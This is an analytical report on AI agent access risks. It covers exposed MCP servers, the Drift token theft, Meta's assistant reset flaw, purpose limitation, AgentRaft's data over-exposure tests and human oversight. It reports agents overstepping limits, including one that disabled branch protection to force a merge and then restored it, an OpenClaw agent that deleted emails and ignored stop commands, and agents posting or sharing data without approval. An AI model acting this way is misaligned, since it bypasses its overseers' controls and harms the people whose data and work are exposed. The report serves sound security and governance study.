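Many MCP servers on the public internet are poorly protected. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) collected possible server addresses from eleven sources, including software registries, certificate logs and internet-wide scanners, then used software to send each address MCP's opening message and check for a correct reply. In four rounds between 15 and 24 July 2026, Padilla confirmed 640 servers, ran automated security tests on 414 of them, and checked the most credible findings by hand.

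Of the 414 tested servers, 380 (91.8%) didn't use OAuth, a standard way for an application to get limited access to an account through a token. Some of these servers required a fixed key or token instead, although Padilla sometimes calls the whole group unauthenticated. Only one round separately counted servers whose tools needed no credential at all, and it found 106 among 464 (about 23%).

Across all 640 servers, Padilla found 687 tools that offered a way to run operating system commands without authentication. One server can have several such tools, so this isn't a count of dangerous servers. The manual checks led to 68 vulnerability reports. One concerned a document-processing server that would fetch any address a caller supplied, including an internal one that returns cloud credentials.

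An open server of this kind resembles an agent that uses its creator's credentials and is available to the whole internet, because anyone who calls it can use its operator's authority. Padilla traces the problem to MCP's original design for programs on the same computer, where the operating system restricts access. Support for network connections came later, and the usual setup doesn't require authentication.

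Three days after the third round, 193 of its 464 servers had disappeared, which suggests that many were experiments. But only 9 of the 41 servers that Padilla rated critical were gone, so the most dangerous ones seem to last longer. Padilla worked alone, and the scan left out servers on employees' own computers. The scan's rates are a better guide to what an employee might find online than to the servers a company has approved.

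### Stolen tokens at Salesloft Drift

The largest theft involving an agent's stored credentials did not depend on any decision by the agent. Drift, an AI chat agent from the sales software company Salesloft, held OAuth tokens that connected it to customers' other systems, including the customer records they keep in Salesforce. A person or program with a valid token can use the connection without the customer's password.

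An attacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June 2025, according to an investigation by Mandiant, a Google-owned security company (The Hacker News, 2025). The attacker downloaded material from the code repositories, later entered Drift's cloud environment, and took the tokens there. CyberScoop reported at the time that Salesloft had not explained how the attacker got into either system or why it had stored the tokens in the cloud environment.

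Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Google's account of the campaign, that the attacker used the tokens to query customers' Salesforce systems between at least 8 and 18 August. The attacker first counted the accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases, then exported records in bulk and searched them for cloud access keys, passwords and other secrets that might open further systems. Tokens for another Drift product also gave the attacker access to a very small number of Google email accounts. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens.

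Google told The Hacker News in August that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. By early September, 22 companies had confirmed that the breach affected them.

The Drift theft could also have happened to an ordinary application with the same connections, because nobody tricked Drift's language model. It still matters for agents because they need many such connections to be useful. It resembles the shared-account pattern on a larger scale, since breaking into one supplier opened the systems of many customers. Narrower permissions would have protected the most data. A chat agent may need to look up a contact, but it probably doesn't need to export thousands of support cases. Shorter-lived tokens would have helped less, because an attacker inside Drift's environment might have collected new ones.

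Aman A. attributes the scale of the theft to stolen tokens, broad permissions and a lack of detection for unusual activity. Google's account supports the first two factors, but the third is less certain, and Obsidian sells that kind of detection.

### Account takeovers through Meta's support assistant

In March 2026, Meta introduced an AI support assistant that could help people regain access to their Instagram accounts. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access to High-Profile Instagram* reported on 1 June that hackers had taken over accounts by asking the assistant to change the associated email address. The assistant shouldn't have been able to make that change for them. Accounts taken over around that time included those of the Obama White House and the cosmetics retailer Sephora.

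Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, gives a more precise cause. A person requesting a password reset could supply an email address, and because of a bug in a separate part of the code, the system sent the reset link there without checking that the address belonged to the account. An attacker could then choose a new password and log in, unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication.

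The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 17 April as the date of the breach, 31 May as the date of its discovery, and 20,225 people as affected. The true number may be lower because, according to SecurityWeek, some of the logins Meta counted may have come from the accounts' real owners. Meta included accounts without two-factor authentication whose passwords the tool had reset and which attackers had likely entered.

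Meta says it disabled the tool and cancelled the outstanding reset links on the day it identified the attacks. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* reported that more users lost access on 2 June, after a spokesperson said the problem was fixed. Users of the channels where hackers had shared the method said it still worked.

Meta maintains that the assistant itself worked as intended. Vissers argues in *The Meta AI security incident shows the risk of unauthorized agentic workflows* that the failure was broader, because the agent combined legitimate steps into a process that nobody had authorised. Vissers works for Blue41, which sells monitoring of agents' behaviour, and wrote before Meta published its explanation. If Meta's explanation is right, there is a simpler remedy than monitoring, which is for ordinary software to compare the address with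 the one on file and refuse to send the link if they differ, however the request is worded. A web form using the same faulty code would presumably have had the same weakness.

The incident still has the same structure as the creator-credential pattern. Anyone could talk to the assistant, it could start a reset for other people's accounts, and nothing reliably checked whether the person asking had a right to the account. Meta said it would fix the missing check before relaunching the tool.

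### Do agents create new access problems or inherit old ones?

Cosgrove (2026) argues in *AI agents don’t create new risk. They inherit it* that agents amplify existing risks through the access they inherit. Much of the evidence fits this. Forgotten accounts, shared passwords and keys pasted into configuration files all caused trouble before agents existed. The Drift attacker stole ordinary tokens, and Meta's system lacked a standard check. Goel likewise attributes many of the risks to excessive authority in the environment rather than to new kinds of vulnerability.

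But the view is less convincing for creator credentials. The contractor in the first example had no access to the customer database until the builder shared the agent, which let the contractor use the administrator's existing rights. A shared report that runs on its author's login can also give people new access, but it shows a fixed selection of data. An agent with a general database tool lets each user choose what to ask for, so its builder can't know in advance what it will disclose.

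A company that accepts Cosgrove's argument might clean up its employees' permissions. That would help when an agent's builder has more access than the job requires, but not when the builder needs administrator rights. A review of the contractor's accounts would also find nothing wrong, because the contractor has no account on the customer database. To find the contractor's route to the database, the reviewer has to check who can use each agent and whose credentials it uses.

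## When does an agent's data access exceed its documented purpose?

An agent can run on the right person's credentials and still handle more data than its job requires. A salesperson may be allowed to open every customer record, so an agent using the salesperson's credentials to write a weekly summary could open them all too. The last condition of the four-part pattern covers this excess. To apply it, a company needs a usable record of the agent's purpose and a definition of "access".

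### Needed, permitted, read and sent

"Access" can mean the data an agent is permitted to open, the data it opens, or the data it passes on. A company can compare each of these with the data needed for the documented purpose.

| Data | In the case of the sales agent | Where the company can look |
|---|---|---|
| Needed | Name, value, stage and expected closing date of each open deal | The record of the agent's purpose |
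| Permitted | Every customer record, the whole shared drive, the inbox | The permissions behind its credentials |
| Read | Full customer records for the open deals, and emails about stalled ones | The results its tools return |
| Sent | The summary in the company's chat | The content of its outgoing messages |

In this case, the agent can access more data than it needs because it runs on its builder's credentials. The extra access does no harm as long as the agent leaves that data alone, but it determines how much data an attacker could reach or a mistake could affect.

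An agent often reads more than it needs because its tools return too much. For example, a sales agent requests the open deals, and the database tool returns each customer's full record, including phone numbers, payment history and the sales team's notes. This data stays in the context window for the rest of the session. Some of it may also end up in logs or in the agent's long-term memory, where the agent could use it weeks later for another task.

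The model selects which details the agent sends. Suppose a salesperson has noted that a deal stalled because the buyer is in hospital. The weekly summary only needs to say that the deal stalled, but the agent may include the hospital stay because it explains the delay. Everyone in the channel then learns about the buyer's health.

An agent can even share personal data that it inferred rather than read. In January 2026, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published a report on agents. Its chapter *Data protection and privacy risks* describes how agents can rapidly infer new personal information. From a few late payments and a tense email, the sales agent might conclude that a sole trader is close to bankruptcy and tell the whole channel. No permission setting covers that conclusion, because it wasn't stored in any system.

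Narrowing an agent's permissions for each task limits what it can read and send, but the agent can still exceed its documented purpose. For example, an agent that can read only the records of active deals can still reveal that a buyer is in hospital.

### Purpose drift

Suppose the company recorded the sales agent's purpose accurately in January. In March, the sales director wants to know why deals stall, so the builder connects the agent to the customer support tickets. In May, the agent also starts drafting commission statements, which requires employees' pay data. Both changes are reasonable, but nobody updates the record. The agent's work now requires two sources of data that its documented purpose does not.

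A reviewer who compares the agent's access with the record will find the mismatch, but can't tell from that alone whether to change the access or the record. If the company wants the commission statements, it should assess their use as a new purpose and perhaps give them to a separate agent. If the director lost interest in the support tickets after a month, someone should disconnect them.

An agent's use of data can also go beyond its documented purpose without anyone adding a task or a tool. The ICO warns that future agents may seek out new personal information, or reuse information that an organisation collected for something else, to pursue a goal that a person set. For example, the sales agent might search the shared drive for reasons why one colleague's deals have stalled, and open a list of planned redundancies.

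Drift is hard to find if the record is vague. If the company writes that the agent "supports the sales team", almost any data fits the purpose and the agent will rarely match the four-part pattern. The ICO sees a risk that organisations will define purposes too broadly in order to cover every potential operation. A useful record names the tasks, the data each one needs and who receives the results.

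### Purpose limitation and data minimisation

For personal data, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) makes this comparison a legal matter. The UK has its own version of the regulation, with the same two principles in Article 5:

- Purpose limitation, in Article 5(1)(b), requires an organisation to collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and not to process it further in a way that is incompatible with them.
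- Data minimisation, in Article 5(1)(c), requires the data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for those purposes.

The GDPR counts retrieving and consulting data as processing. An agent that reads thousands of customer files to summarise forty deals may therefore breach data minimisation even if it doesn't send the files to anyone. The regulation doesn't protect confidential information that isn't about people, such as the valuation models in the finance agent's briefings, so a company has to set its own rules for that information.

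In *Managing agents in the age of agentic AI*, Webber, a lawyer at the software company Riskonnect, writes that after purpose drift an organisation may need a different legal basis for the processing, may have to give people new information about it, and must assess its impact if the risk to them is likely to be high. Webber recommends assessing every field an agent can reach before deployment. For example, a purchasing agent may not need a supplier's litigation files if a risk score would do.

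In its report, the ICO says an organisation shouldn't give an agent information just because it might be useful later, and must have a justifiable reason for the agent to use it. The ICO compares this to least privilege. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) points out that the report is not formal guidance.

The people the ICO consulted disagreed about how to put this into practice. Many wanted the organisation or user to choose in advance which information and systems an agent may use for a specific purpose. Some suggested opening up more data once the agent had proved that it works correctly. Others preferred broad access from the start, because agents perform better with more context. The ICO's position seems compatible with gradual expansion if each step has a reason, but is hard to reconcile with broad access by default.

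### Documenting data flows, tools and memory

*Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection*, published by Spain's data protection agency (AEPD) in February 2026, treats an agent as a means of processing data and never as a purpose in itself. It suggests starting with how a person would do the same job. If an agent books business trips, the company can ask which data an office assistant or a travel agency would need.

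In another of its examples, a company wants to know whether an employee is on the guest list for an event. An agent could download the list and search it, but that would mean processing every guest's personal data. It could instead ask the organiser whether that one person is on the list. Both methods answer the question, so how much data the agent reads depends on how the company designed the task.

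The GDPR already requires a record of processing activities, a catalogue of what an organisation does with personal data. The AEPD says an organisation must update this record when it automates an activity, and check whether the categories of data, recipients, retention periods or transfers abroad have changed. The law sets only minimum contents for the record, so a company can add the agent's tools and data sources to it. Iglesias writes in *AEPD Publishes Guidance On Agentic Artificial Intelligence From A Data Protection Perspective* that the organisation must also design and document the data flows.

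The flows matter because an agent can disclose data before its final answer. The AEPD describes each call to an internet tool or service as a partial output that may contain personal data and that the user may never see. If the sales agent sends a customer's name to an outside company-lookup service, the name has left the company, even if its summary doesn't mention that customer.

The AEPD recommends a policy for each processing activity on which repositories and services the agent may use. A catalogue of approved services can act as a whitelist. For example, an agent that answers regulatory questions doesn't need web access if the company supplies an up-to-date collection of the rules. The AEPD also applies data minimisation to individual steps. An agent doesn't need the recipient's name to check an email's syntax. It does need the name to send the email, but it doesn't need to analyse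 the content at that step.

An agent's memory can carry data from one purpose to another. If the agent keeps everything in one store and chooses what to use, pay data from the commission statements might turn up in the weekly sales summary. The AEPD suggests separating memory by activity, and where necessary by case and user, so that a login someone supplied for one purpose isn't available for another. It also recommends strict retention periods and an option to turn off persistent memory.

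Logs need similar care because a language model that serves several agents may log the prompts from all of them, and together these can amount to detailed profiles of employees and customers. The AEPD proposes that the shared model log little more than the origin and type of each request. Each activity would keep its own detailed log, so the company could still trace what an agent did.

The AEPD also includes the Rule of Two, but only as a minimum threshold for security, which leaves out duties such as data minimisation.

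### Later regulatory positions

Regulators have kept to this approach since February. In a follow-up on 24 March, the AEPD warned that adding an agent to a process usually changes the data processing and requires a new compliance review (apd.cat, *1 call from an AI agent = 1 new data output*, 2026). In October, it told users of agents to grant "keys, not blank cheques" (Hennis, *AI Agents Need Keys, Not Blank Cheques*, 2026).

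Hong Kong's privacy regulator, the PCPD, issued guidance on 25 August. The accompanying press release, *Privacy Commissioner’s Office (1) Follows up on Three Cases* (2026), lists extensive access and "function creep" among the risks. It recommends clear rules that limit which information and systems an agent may use for a specific purpose.

The UK's ICO (2026) announced in May that it would write dedicated guidance on agents and a code of practice on AI. It was still preparing the code in August, according to Arnold & Porter's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026).

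Ireland's Data Protection Commission reports in its *DPC statement on AI agents* (4 December 2026) that several technology companies supplying AI agents had planned to train AI models on private messages obtained through agents and similar tools. The regulator told them that this would breach the GDPR, and they committed not to do it. A company that uses an agent can therefore record the agent's purpose accurately while the supplier plans to use the same data for something else.

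The Irish statement also mentions people who email someone whose inbox is connected to an agent. They probably don't know that the agent can read their messages. The same applies to customers who email the sales team.

Some legal scholars doubt that purpose limitation can work for agents at all. Minssen writes in *When 'agentic AI' meets data protection law* that agents that pursue open-ended goals and create their own workflows challenge the assumptions behind it. This is a serious problem for a general assistant, whose user may ask for anything, but less so for an agent with one job, such as the sales agent. Employers also restrict which files people may open, even when their jobs are open-ended.

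### A formula for over-exposed data

Data over-exposure occurs when an agent sends a third party more data than the user intended or the task required. *AgentRaft* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents software that tests agents for it. In the paper's example, which involves no attacker, a user asks an agent to send an auditor the date and amount of a payment. The agent reads the full transaction record and also sends the credit card number and its security code.

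Lin and colleagues call a tool that retrieves the user's data a source, and a tool that delivers data to a third party a sink. They draw a trust boundary around the user and the components that process data only on the user's behalf. Anyone else is a third party, including a colleague who receives an email. They define the over-exposed data, D_OE, as:

D_OE = (D_trans ∖ (D_nec ∪ D_int)) ∩ D_total

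- D_total is all the data that the source returned.
- D_trans is the data from the source that the agent passed to the sink.
- D_int is the data that the user explicitly asked to send.
- D_nec is the data that the user didn't ask to send but without which the task would fail.

An agent has over-exposed data if it sent any data from the source that the user didn't ask for and the task didn't need.

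Suppose a salesperson asks the sales agent to arrange a delivery with a freight company and give the company the customer's name, the product, the quantity and the delivery date. The agent retrieves a record with twelve fields and emails nine of them to the company.

| Fields in the record | Asked for or necessary? | Sent? | Over-exposed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer name, product, quantity, delivery date | Asked for (D_int) | Yes | No |
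| Delivery address | Necessary (D_nec) | Yes | No |
| Contact person, phone number, contract value, discount | Neither | Yes | Yes |
| Contact email, credit rating, internal notes | Neither | No | No |

D_trans contains nine fields. The salesperson asked for four of them and the task required one more, so the remaining four are over-exposed. The final step, intersecting with D_total, removes none of these four because they all came from the record.

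Deciding which fields are necessary is the difficult part. A driver might find the phone number useful, but Lin and colleagues count a field as necessary only if the agent couldn't fulfil the request without it. If the freight company refuses orders without a phone number, the number moves into D_nec, leaving three over-exposed fields.

### How AgentRaft tests an agent

AgentRaft first builds a call graph, a map of which tools can pass data to which others. It compares the type of data each tool returns with the type every other tool accepts, and discards the pairs that don't match. A language model then removes pairs whose types match but that make no sense together. For example, a tool that reads email and a tool that reads files both handle text, but the body of an email doesn't help open a file. AgentRaft then searches the graph for every non-looping path from a source to a sink.

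For each path, AgentRaft uses simulated files and chooses which fields the user wants to send, so D_int is known before the test begins. A language model then turns the files and chosen fields into a realistic request that should make the agent follow the path, such as emailing a payment date to an auditor. Lin and colleagues used five requests per path.

AgentRaft then runs the agent and records what enters and leaves each tool. A language model matches the outgoing text to the original fields, because the agent may have reworded or combined them. For each extra field, three models (GPT-4.1, Qwen3-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2) decide by majority vote whether the request would have failed without it. In a test on 168 over-exposed fields, the three models together missed 3 and wrongly flagged 4 others, while the best single model missed 22 and wrongly flagged 8.

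### What AgentRaft found

Lin and colleagues built four test agents, for office work, software development, social media and data analysis. They modelled the agents' tools on common types among 6,675 tools in a public MCP directory. AgentRaft tested 474 paths and reported over-exposure on 319. Human reviewers confirmed 295 of these reports, a precision of 92.48%.

The researchers also measured how quickly AgentRaft finds over-exposure, using 76 confirmed paths from the office agent. It found 75 of the paths (98.68%) with 150 requests. Requests that a language model wrote without the call graph revealed only 9, even with the same three-model vote. But the 76 paths came from AgentRaft's own earlier results, so this figure doesn't show what share of all over-exposure it would find. Lin and colleagues don't report that share, because nobody has a complete list to compare against.

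AgentRaft then tested the same 474 paths on five existing agents (Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, OpenClaw and Hermes), for a total of 2,370 tests. The agent followed the intended path at least once in 2,337 tests, and AgentRaft found over-exposure in 759 of those 2,337 (32.48%). A test counted as over-exposure if any of its five requests led to it, so the rate per request was lower, at 26.31%. When agents over-exposed data, about 80% of the fields they sent were unnecessary.

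Over-exposure affected 47% of the tests with social media tools and 44% of those with office tools, but only 10% of those for data analysis. Of the five agents, Claude Code had the lowest rate for single requests (11.67%) and Codex the highest (33.60%).

All five agents used the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so these differences come mainly from the software around the model. An agent that forwards whole tool results will probably expose more data than an agent that extracts the relevant part first. The shared model also means the results don't show how Claude Code or Codex performs with its usual model. The data was simulated, and people checked only some of the 759 findings. If false alarms were as common as in the earlier test, about 57 of the findings would be wrong.

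### What AgentRaft doesn't measure

AgentRaft measures over-exposure against the user's current request, not the agent's documented purpose. In the delivery example, it would report four over-exposed fields. But the sales agent's documented purpose is to write a weekly summary, which doesn't involve freight companies, so sending any of the nine fields exceeds that purpose. If the salesperson had asked the agent to send all twelve fields, AgentRaft's formula would give no over-exposure, whatever purpose the company had documented.

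Excessive reading inside the trust boundary doesn't count either. The agent read the customer's credit rating and the internal notes without needing them, but didn't send them on. Even reading every record in the database wouldn't have counted. That reading could still breach data minimisation, and it would leave more data in the context window for an attacker to steal.

The test requests also state exactly which fields the user wants to send. Real users are often less precise, and a request like "send the auditor what they need" leaves the agent and any judge guessing at the limit. Lin and colleagues add that the call graph may need frequent checks if tools change while the agent is running.

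Before releasing an agent, a company could still use AgentRaft to find tools that return too much data and paths that pass the excess on. It would need a separate check, including at runtime, of whether the agent's permissions and the data it reads fit the documented purpose.

### How often companies see agents exceed their scope

According to Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research*, a 2026 survey by the research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) asked 202 IT and security leaders about their agents' behaviour more broadly. Their organisations had at least 1,000 employees and were deploying or evaluating agents. EMA prepared the survey report for Cequence, which sells security products for agents.

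TechInformed reports that 65% of the respondents said an agent had acted outside its intended scope or authorised access. This total consists of 29% who reported a measurable impact and 36% who caught the problem before it did material harm. The 29% and 36% are shares of all respondents, although SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) presents them as shares of the 65%.

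The survey also found that 94% of respondents were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed. But only 32.7% said they limited each agent's access to its task, so at least 61% were confident without this safeguard. According to SecureWorld, another 38.1% gave agents broad access and reviewed it periodically, 7.9% gave broad access and rarely or never reviewed it, and nearly 11% gave agents all the permissions of whoever deployed them. Almost 9% had no consistent process.

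Christopher Steffen, who wrote the EMA report, told Infosecurity Magazine that most organisations have policies but don't always enforce them (*65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*). The survey supports this for permissions but provides less evidence about data, because an agent can exceed its scope by deleting a file or making a purchase, and the report doesn't break down the impacts by type. Respondents also had to judge for themselves what an agent's intended scope was, which is difficult if nobody has recorded it.

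The 65% is a share of organisations, not agents. Nearly 40% of respondents ran more than 20 agents, and a single incident with any of them was enough for a "yes", so the figure doesn't measure how likely a given agent is to exceed its scope.

Other answers help explain how purpose drift can go unnoticed. Only 34% of respondents said their organisation checks an agent's authorisation when it attempts an action, while 38% rely on periodic reviews and 21% on standing permissions. Another question found that 46% couldn't easily produce a complete record of what a given agent had done in the past 30 days. Without such a record, a company can compare an agent's documented purpose with its permissions, but not with what the agent has read or sent.

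## How much does weak human oversight add?

When an agent exceeds its documented purpose, the damage depends partly on whether a person can step in. Someone can approve an action before the agent takes it, stop the agent while it is running, or review its logs afterwards. Only requiring approval can prevent the first harmful action. Stopping the agent limits the damage to what it has already done, and a review helps the company repair that damage and avoid a repeat.

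The sales agent runs on Monday mornings with nobody approving its steps or watching it, so a review of its logs is the only oversight it could have.

### Approval before an action

When approval is switched on, the software around the model shows each tool call to a person and makes the call only after the person agrees, so the model can't skip this step. A written instruction to "ask before you send anything" is weaker because it works only if the model follows it.

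Approval fails most simply when users turn it off. *Most risky AI agent behavior needs no attacker* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Pluto Security, which monitors how organisations use AI, found this had happened at least once in 94% of organisations with heavy agent use. Heavy use means at least 1,000 sessions a month with a reported permission setting, so one session in a thousand is enough to put an organisation in the 94%. Yotam Perkal, Pluto's director of security research, pointed out that the figure isn't a share of users.

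Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how often users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, let it act without asking them to approve each action, which it does by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to more than 40%. Anthropic attributes the rise to growing trust, and partly to users adjusting the default to suit themselves.

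Neither figure includes people who leave the prompts on but have stopped reading them. If an agent makes 50 harmless permission requests a day, its user will have approved about 1,000 after a month of work and learned to expect harmless requests. The user may well approve the first harmful one too, and the company's records would then show that a person approved every action. Heavy use gives this habit plenty of time to form. In a later study, Anthropic found that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool.

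A careful approver may also lack the information to judge a request. If the sales agent asks to open a customer's record, the request looks the same whether the weekly summary or a stranger's email prompted it.

Human involvement is less common on complex tasks. Anthropic also examined 998,481 tool calls that customers' software made through its public interface. Humans were involved in some way in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% of calls on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. One likely reason is that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

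Across all these calls, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, and 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as emailing a customer. These numbers are reassuring, but the true share with human involvement is probably below 73%, because manual checks found that Claude, which classified the calls, sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. The 0.8% still amounts to about 8,000 actions in the sample. Anthropic also had to judge each call in isolation, and risk patterns usually cause harm through a sequence of calls that look harmless individually.

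### How far companies have given up approval

Of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in one survey, 70% said that AI in their organisations now decides or acts in cases that needed a person's sign-off a year earlier, according to Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*. Illumio, which sells software for containing intrusions in company networks, published the survey. As Lagonsin (2026), in *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*, reports, it covered ten markets. The respondents were more cautious about specific tasks:

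| Action without human review | Respondents comfortable with it |
|---|---|
| Running a security investigation | 32% |
| Deploying code changes | 29% |
| Granting or revoking access permissions | 26% |

The 70% figure is therefore less dramatic than it sounds, because an organisation that lets an agent close routine support tickets could truthfully answer "yes" even if it requires approval for everything important. Darktrace, another security vendor, asked a narrower question about security operations centres, the teams that watch for and respond to attacks. Only 14% of the professionals it surveyed let AI act there independently, including taking some steps to fix problems, while 70% let it act with human approval.

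About three quarters (76%) of the organisations in Illumio's survey had seen a security problem or warning sign involving AI in the past year. The most common one that Lagonsin lists, at 35%, was a recommendation that would have created a security risk if followed. These near misses suggest that someone was checking the recommendations. The other issues are closer to overreach: 26% said an agent or tool had connected to a system without security approval, 24% said AI had reached data it shouldn't have, and 24% said it had produced or triggered an unauthorised action.

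### The internal agent at Meta

An incident at Meta in March 2026 shows that a missing approval can matter even when the agent's own action looks minor. The Information first reported the incident, based on internal communications and an incident report, and Meta confirmed it. The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* summarises what followed.

1. An employee posted a technical question on an internal forum.
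2. A software engineer used an in-house agent to analyse the question.
3. The agent posted its answer on the forum, although the engineer hadn't approved this.
4. Another employee followed the advice.
5. For nearly two hours, systems containing sensitive company and user data were open to employees who had no authorisation to see it.

Meta rated the incident "Sev 1", its second-highest severity level. A spokesperson said nobody had mishandled user data and that there was no evidence that anyone had exploited the access or made data public.

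The only thing the agent did without permission was answer a question on a forum, though the press called it "rogue". The post was labeled as written by AI, but the human in the chain trusted the advice and acted on it without checking it, which caused the exposure.

It is also unclear whether approval would have helped. An engineer who knew the subject well might have caught the mistake by reading the draft, but one who had turned to the agent because the question was hard might have approved it. Human colleagues also give bad advice on forums, though they can usually explain where it came from, and they take longer to write it.

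Similar problems have since reached consumers. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Meta's Muse agent gave a buyer a Facebook Marketplace seller's home address and arranged a pickup without telling the seller. An approval prompt would have suited this case much better, because the seller could have quickly judged whether to give out his address. Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) describes internal posts in which employees worried that Muse might be mixing up conversations between accounts and exposing private data.

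### Stopping an agent while it runs

To stop an agent in time, someone has to be watching, recognise the problem, and have a control that works. Telling the agent to stop may not work, because the model receives the message as just more text. The Decoder reports that Summer Yue, head of safety at Meta's AI division, described in February how an OpenClaw agent deleted her emails despite clear instructions not to, and carried on when she told it to stop. Ending the program or revoking the agent's credentials works whatever the model does next.

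Anthropic's measurements suggest that experienced users still monitor the agent. New users of Claude Code, with around 10 sessions, interrupted it in 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted it in about 9%. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed. It argues that rules requiring approval for every action would add friction without necessarily making agents safer.

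The argument is plausible for programming, where a user can test the code and undo a bad change before releasing it. It is weaker for an agent that sends email or pays invoices, because the message or money has gone by the time anyone notices a mistake. Anthropic acknowledges that its findings may not carry over to other fields. It also sells Claude Code, so it benefits if customers and regulators accept less human approval of what agents do.

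Interruptions are a rough measure of safety. In a sample of 500,000, users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because Claude was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). These users were mostly steering the work, and they might not have noticed a harmful step among the ordinary ones. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

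Claude Code also stops on its own to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Most of these pauses are meant to improve the work. Claude offered a choice between approaches in 35% of them and asked for approval or confirmation in only 11%. Anthropic warns that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments. A prompt injection can make this worse, since an attacker has good reason to tell the agent not to ask.

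Agents are harder to watch when they work for longer. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Few people will follow every step for that long. The sales agent starts on a timer, so there may be nobody at the screen.

### Reviewing the logs afterwards

A log is useful if it is complete and somebody reads it. In Illumio's survey, 84% of respondents claimed visibility into how AI systems access data and systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. For example, a company may know that its sales agent connected to the customer database on Monday, but not which records it opened or what it wrote in its emails. After a leak, the company would need those details to know whom to warn.

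A complete log can reveal actions that a later check of the settings would miss. In one of Pluto's cases, a developer asked a coding agent to merge a change into a project. The project's branch protection, a set of rules that blocks changes until they meet certain conditions, stopped the merge. The agent switched the protection off, merged the change, and switched the protection back on. This left the settings in order, but Pluto found the episode in the agent's conversation log.

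Oversight gaps often begin before an agent acts. In the EMA survey, 47% of organisations couldn't reliably inventory all their agents, according to SecureWorld, and they can't review agents they don't know about. Only 54.5% required each agent to have its own identity and enforced the rule, while another 32.2% had the rule but didn't enforce it consistently. When several agents share an account, the log may show an action but not which agent took it.

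Even a complete log is useless unless someone is responsible for reading it. Raghu Nandakumara, Illumio's vice president of industry strategy, told Zorz that the business leader who approved an agent's use should own the outcome, and that the head of security should own the limits on the agent, including how quickly someone can stop it. In his view, security teams become responsible for business decisions by default when nobody else is named. He added that financial regulators in the UK and Australia already expect a named person to be accountable for AI outcomes.

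This division seems sensible for the sales agent. The sales director is more likely than a security analyst to notice that a summary contains pay data, while the analyst is more likely to notice that the agent exported 20,000 records. Somebody still has to assign both jobs, and 62% of respondents agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards.

### Why autonomy multiplies the other conditions

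When an agent acts autonomously, people have fewer chances to interrupt a chain of actions. In the Jira and Cursor test with the cloud credentials, the request for approval was the only chance left.

A simple formula shows why the effect is closer to multiplication than addition. The expected harm from one run of an agent is roughly:

expected harm = p × (1 − c) × d

Here p is the chance that the run goes wrong, c is the chance that a person catches the problem in time, and d is the damage if nobody does. Suppose the sales agent has a 1% chance of leaking everything it can reach, which is either 40 open deals or 20,000 customer records. Suppose also that there is either no reviewer or one who catches 90% of leaks before they happen. These invented numbers give the following expected losses per run.

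| What the agent can reach | A reviewer catches 90% of leaks | Nobody checks |
|---|---|---|
| 40 open deals | 0.04 records | 0.4 records |
| 20,000 customer records | 20 records | 200 records |

Removing the reviewer makes the expected loss ten times larger in both rows, which adds less than half a record per run for the narrow agent and 180 records per run for the broad one. How much weak oversight helps therefore depends on what the agent can reach, and a tool with as little reach as a background calculator needs no supervisor.

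The formula wrongly treats the three quantities as independent. An agent with more tools can attempt longer tasks, and Anthropic found less human involvement in complex tasks than in simple ones, so broad access and weak oversight will tend to occur together. Checks can also fail together. A user who approves the first of three prompts out of habit will probably approve the others, so the prompts are not three independent chances to catch a theft.

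Oversight also limits how long a mistake continues. If the sales agent starts including confidential notes in its summary, it will do so every Monday until someone notices. A monthly review would catch this after four or five summaries, whereas without a reviewer the agent could post 52 in a year.

### What Pluto found in agents' conversations

Pluto's data gives some idea of what goes wrong when people leave agents unsupervised. In September and October 2026, its software rated 74,037 findings in AI conversations as medium risk or higher. Of these, 55% were tool misuse, in which an agent used tools it had legitimate access to in ways that put data or systems at risk. The agent that switched off branch protection fits this description. Prompt injection that hijacked an agent's goal made up less than 1%.

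In September, about one in ten sessions reached at least medium risk when the agent was writing code (10.2%) or building automations and other agents (10.6%), compared with 3.2% when it produced something else, such as a document. In the median organisation, 55% of the people using coding agents weren't developers. Pluto hasn't broken its findings down by role, so it is unclear whether these users switch off prompts more often than developers do.

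These percentages need careful interpretation because they come from a vendor's own customers and rely on automated ratings. Many findings are pattern matches that nobody has confirmed as attacks. For instance, Pluto reports that on 47% of the machines with a critical alert, an agent had run a recursive delete, a command that erases a folder and everything in it. The command can destroy a company's work, but programmers also routinely use it to clear temporary files.

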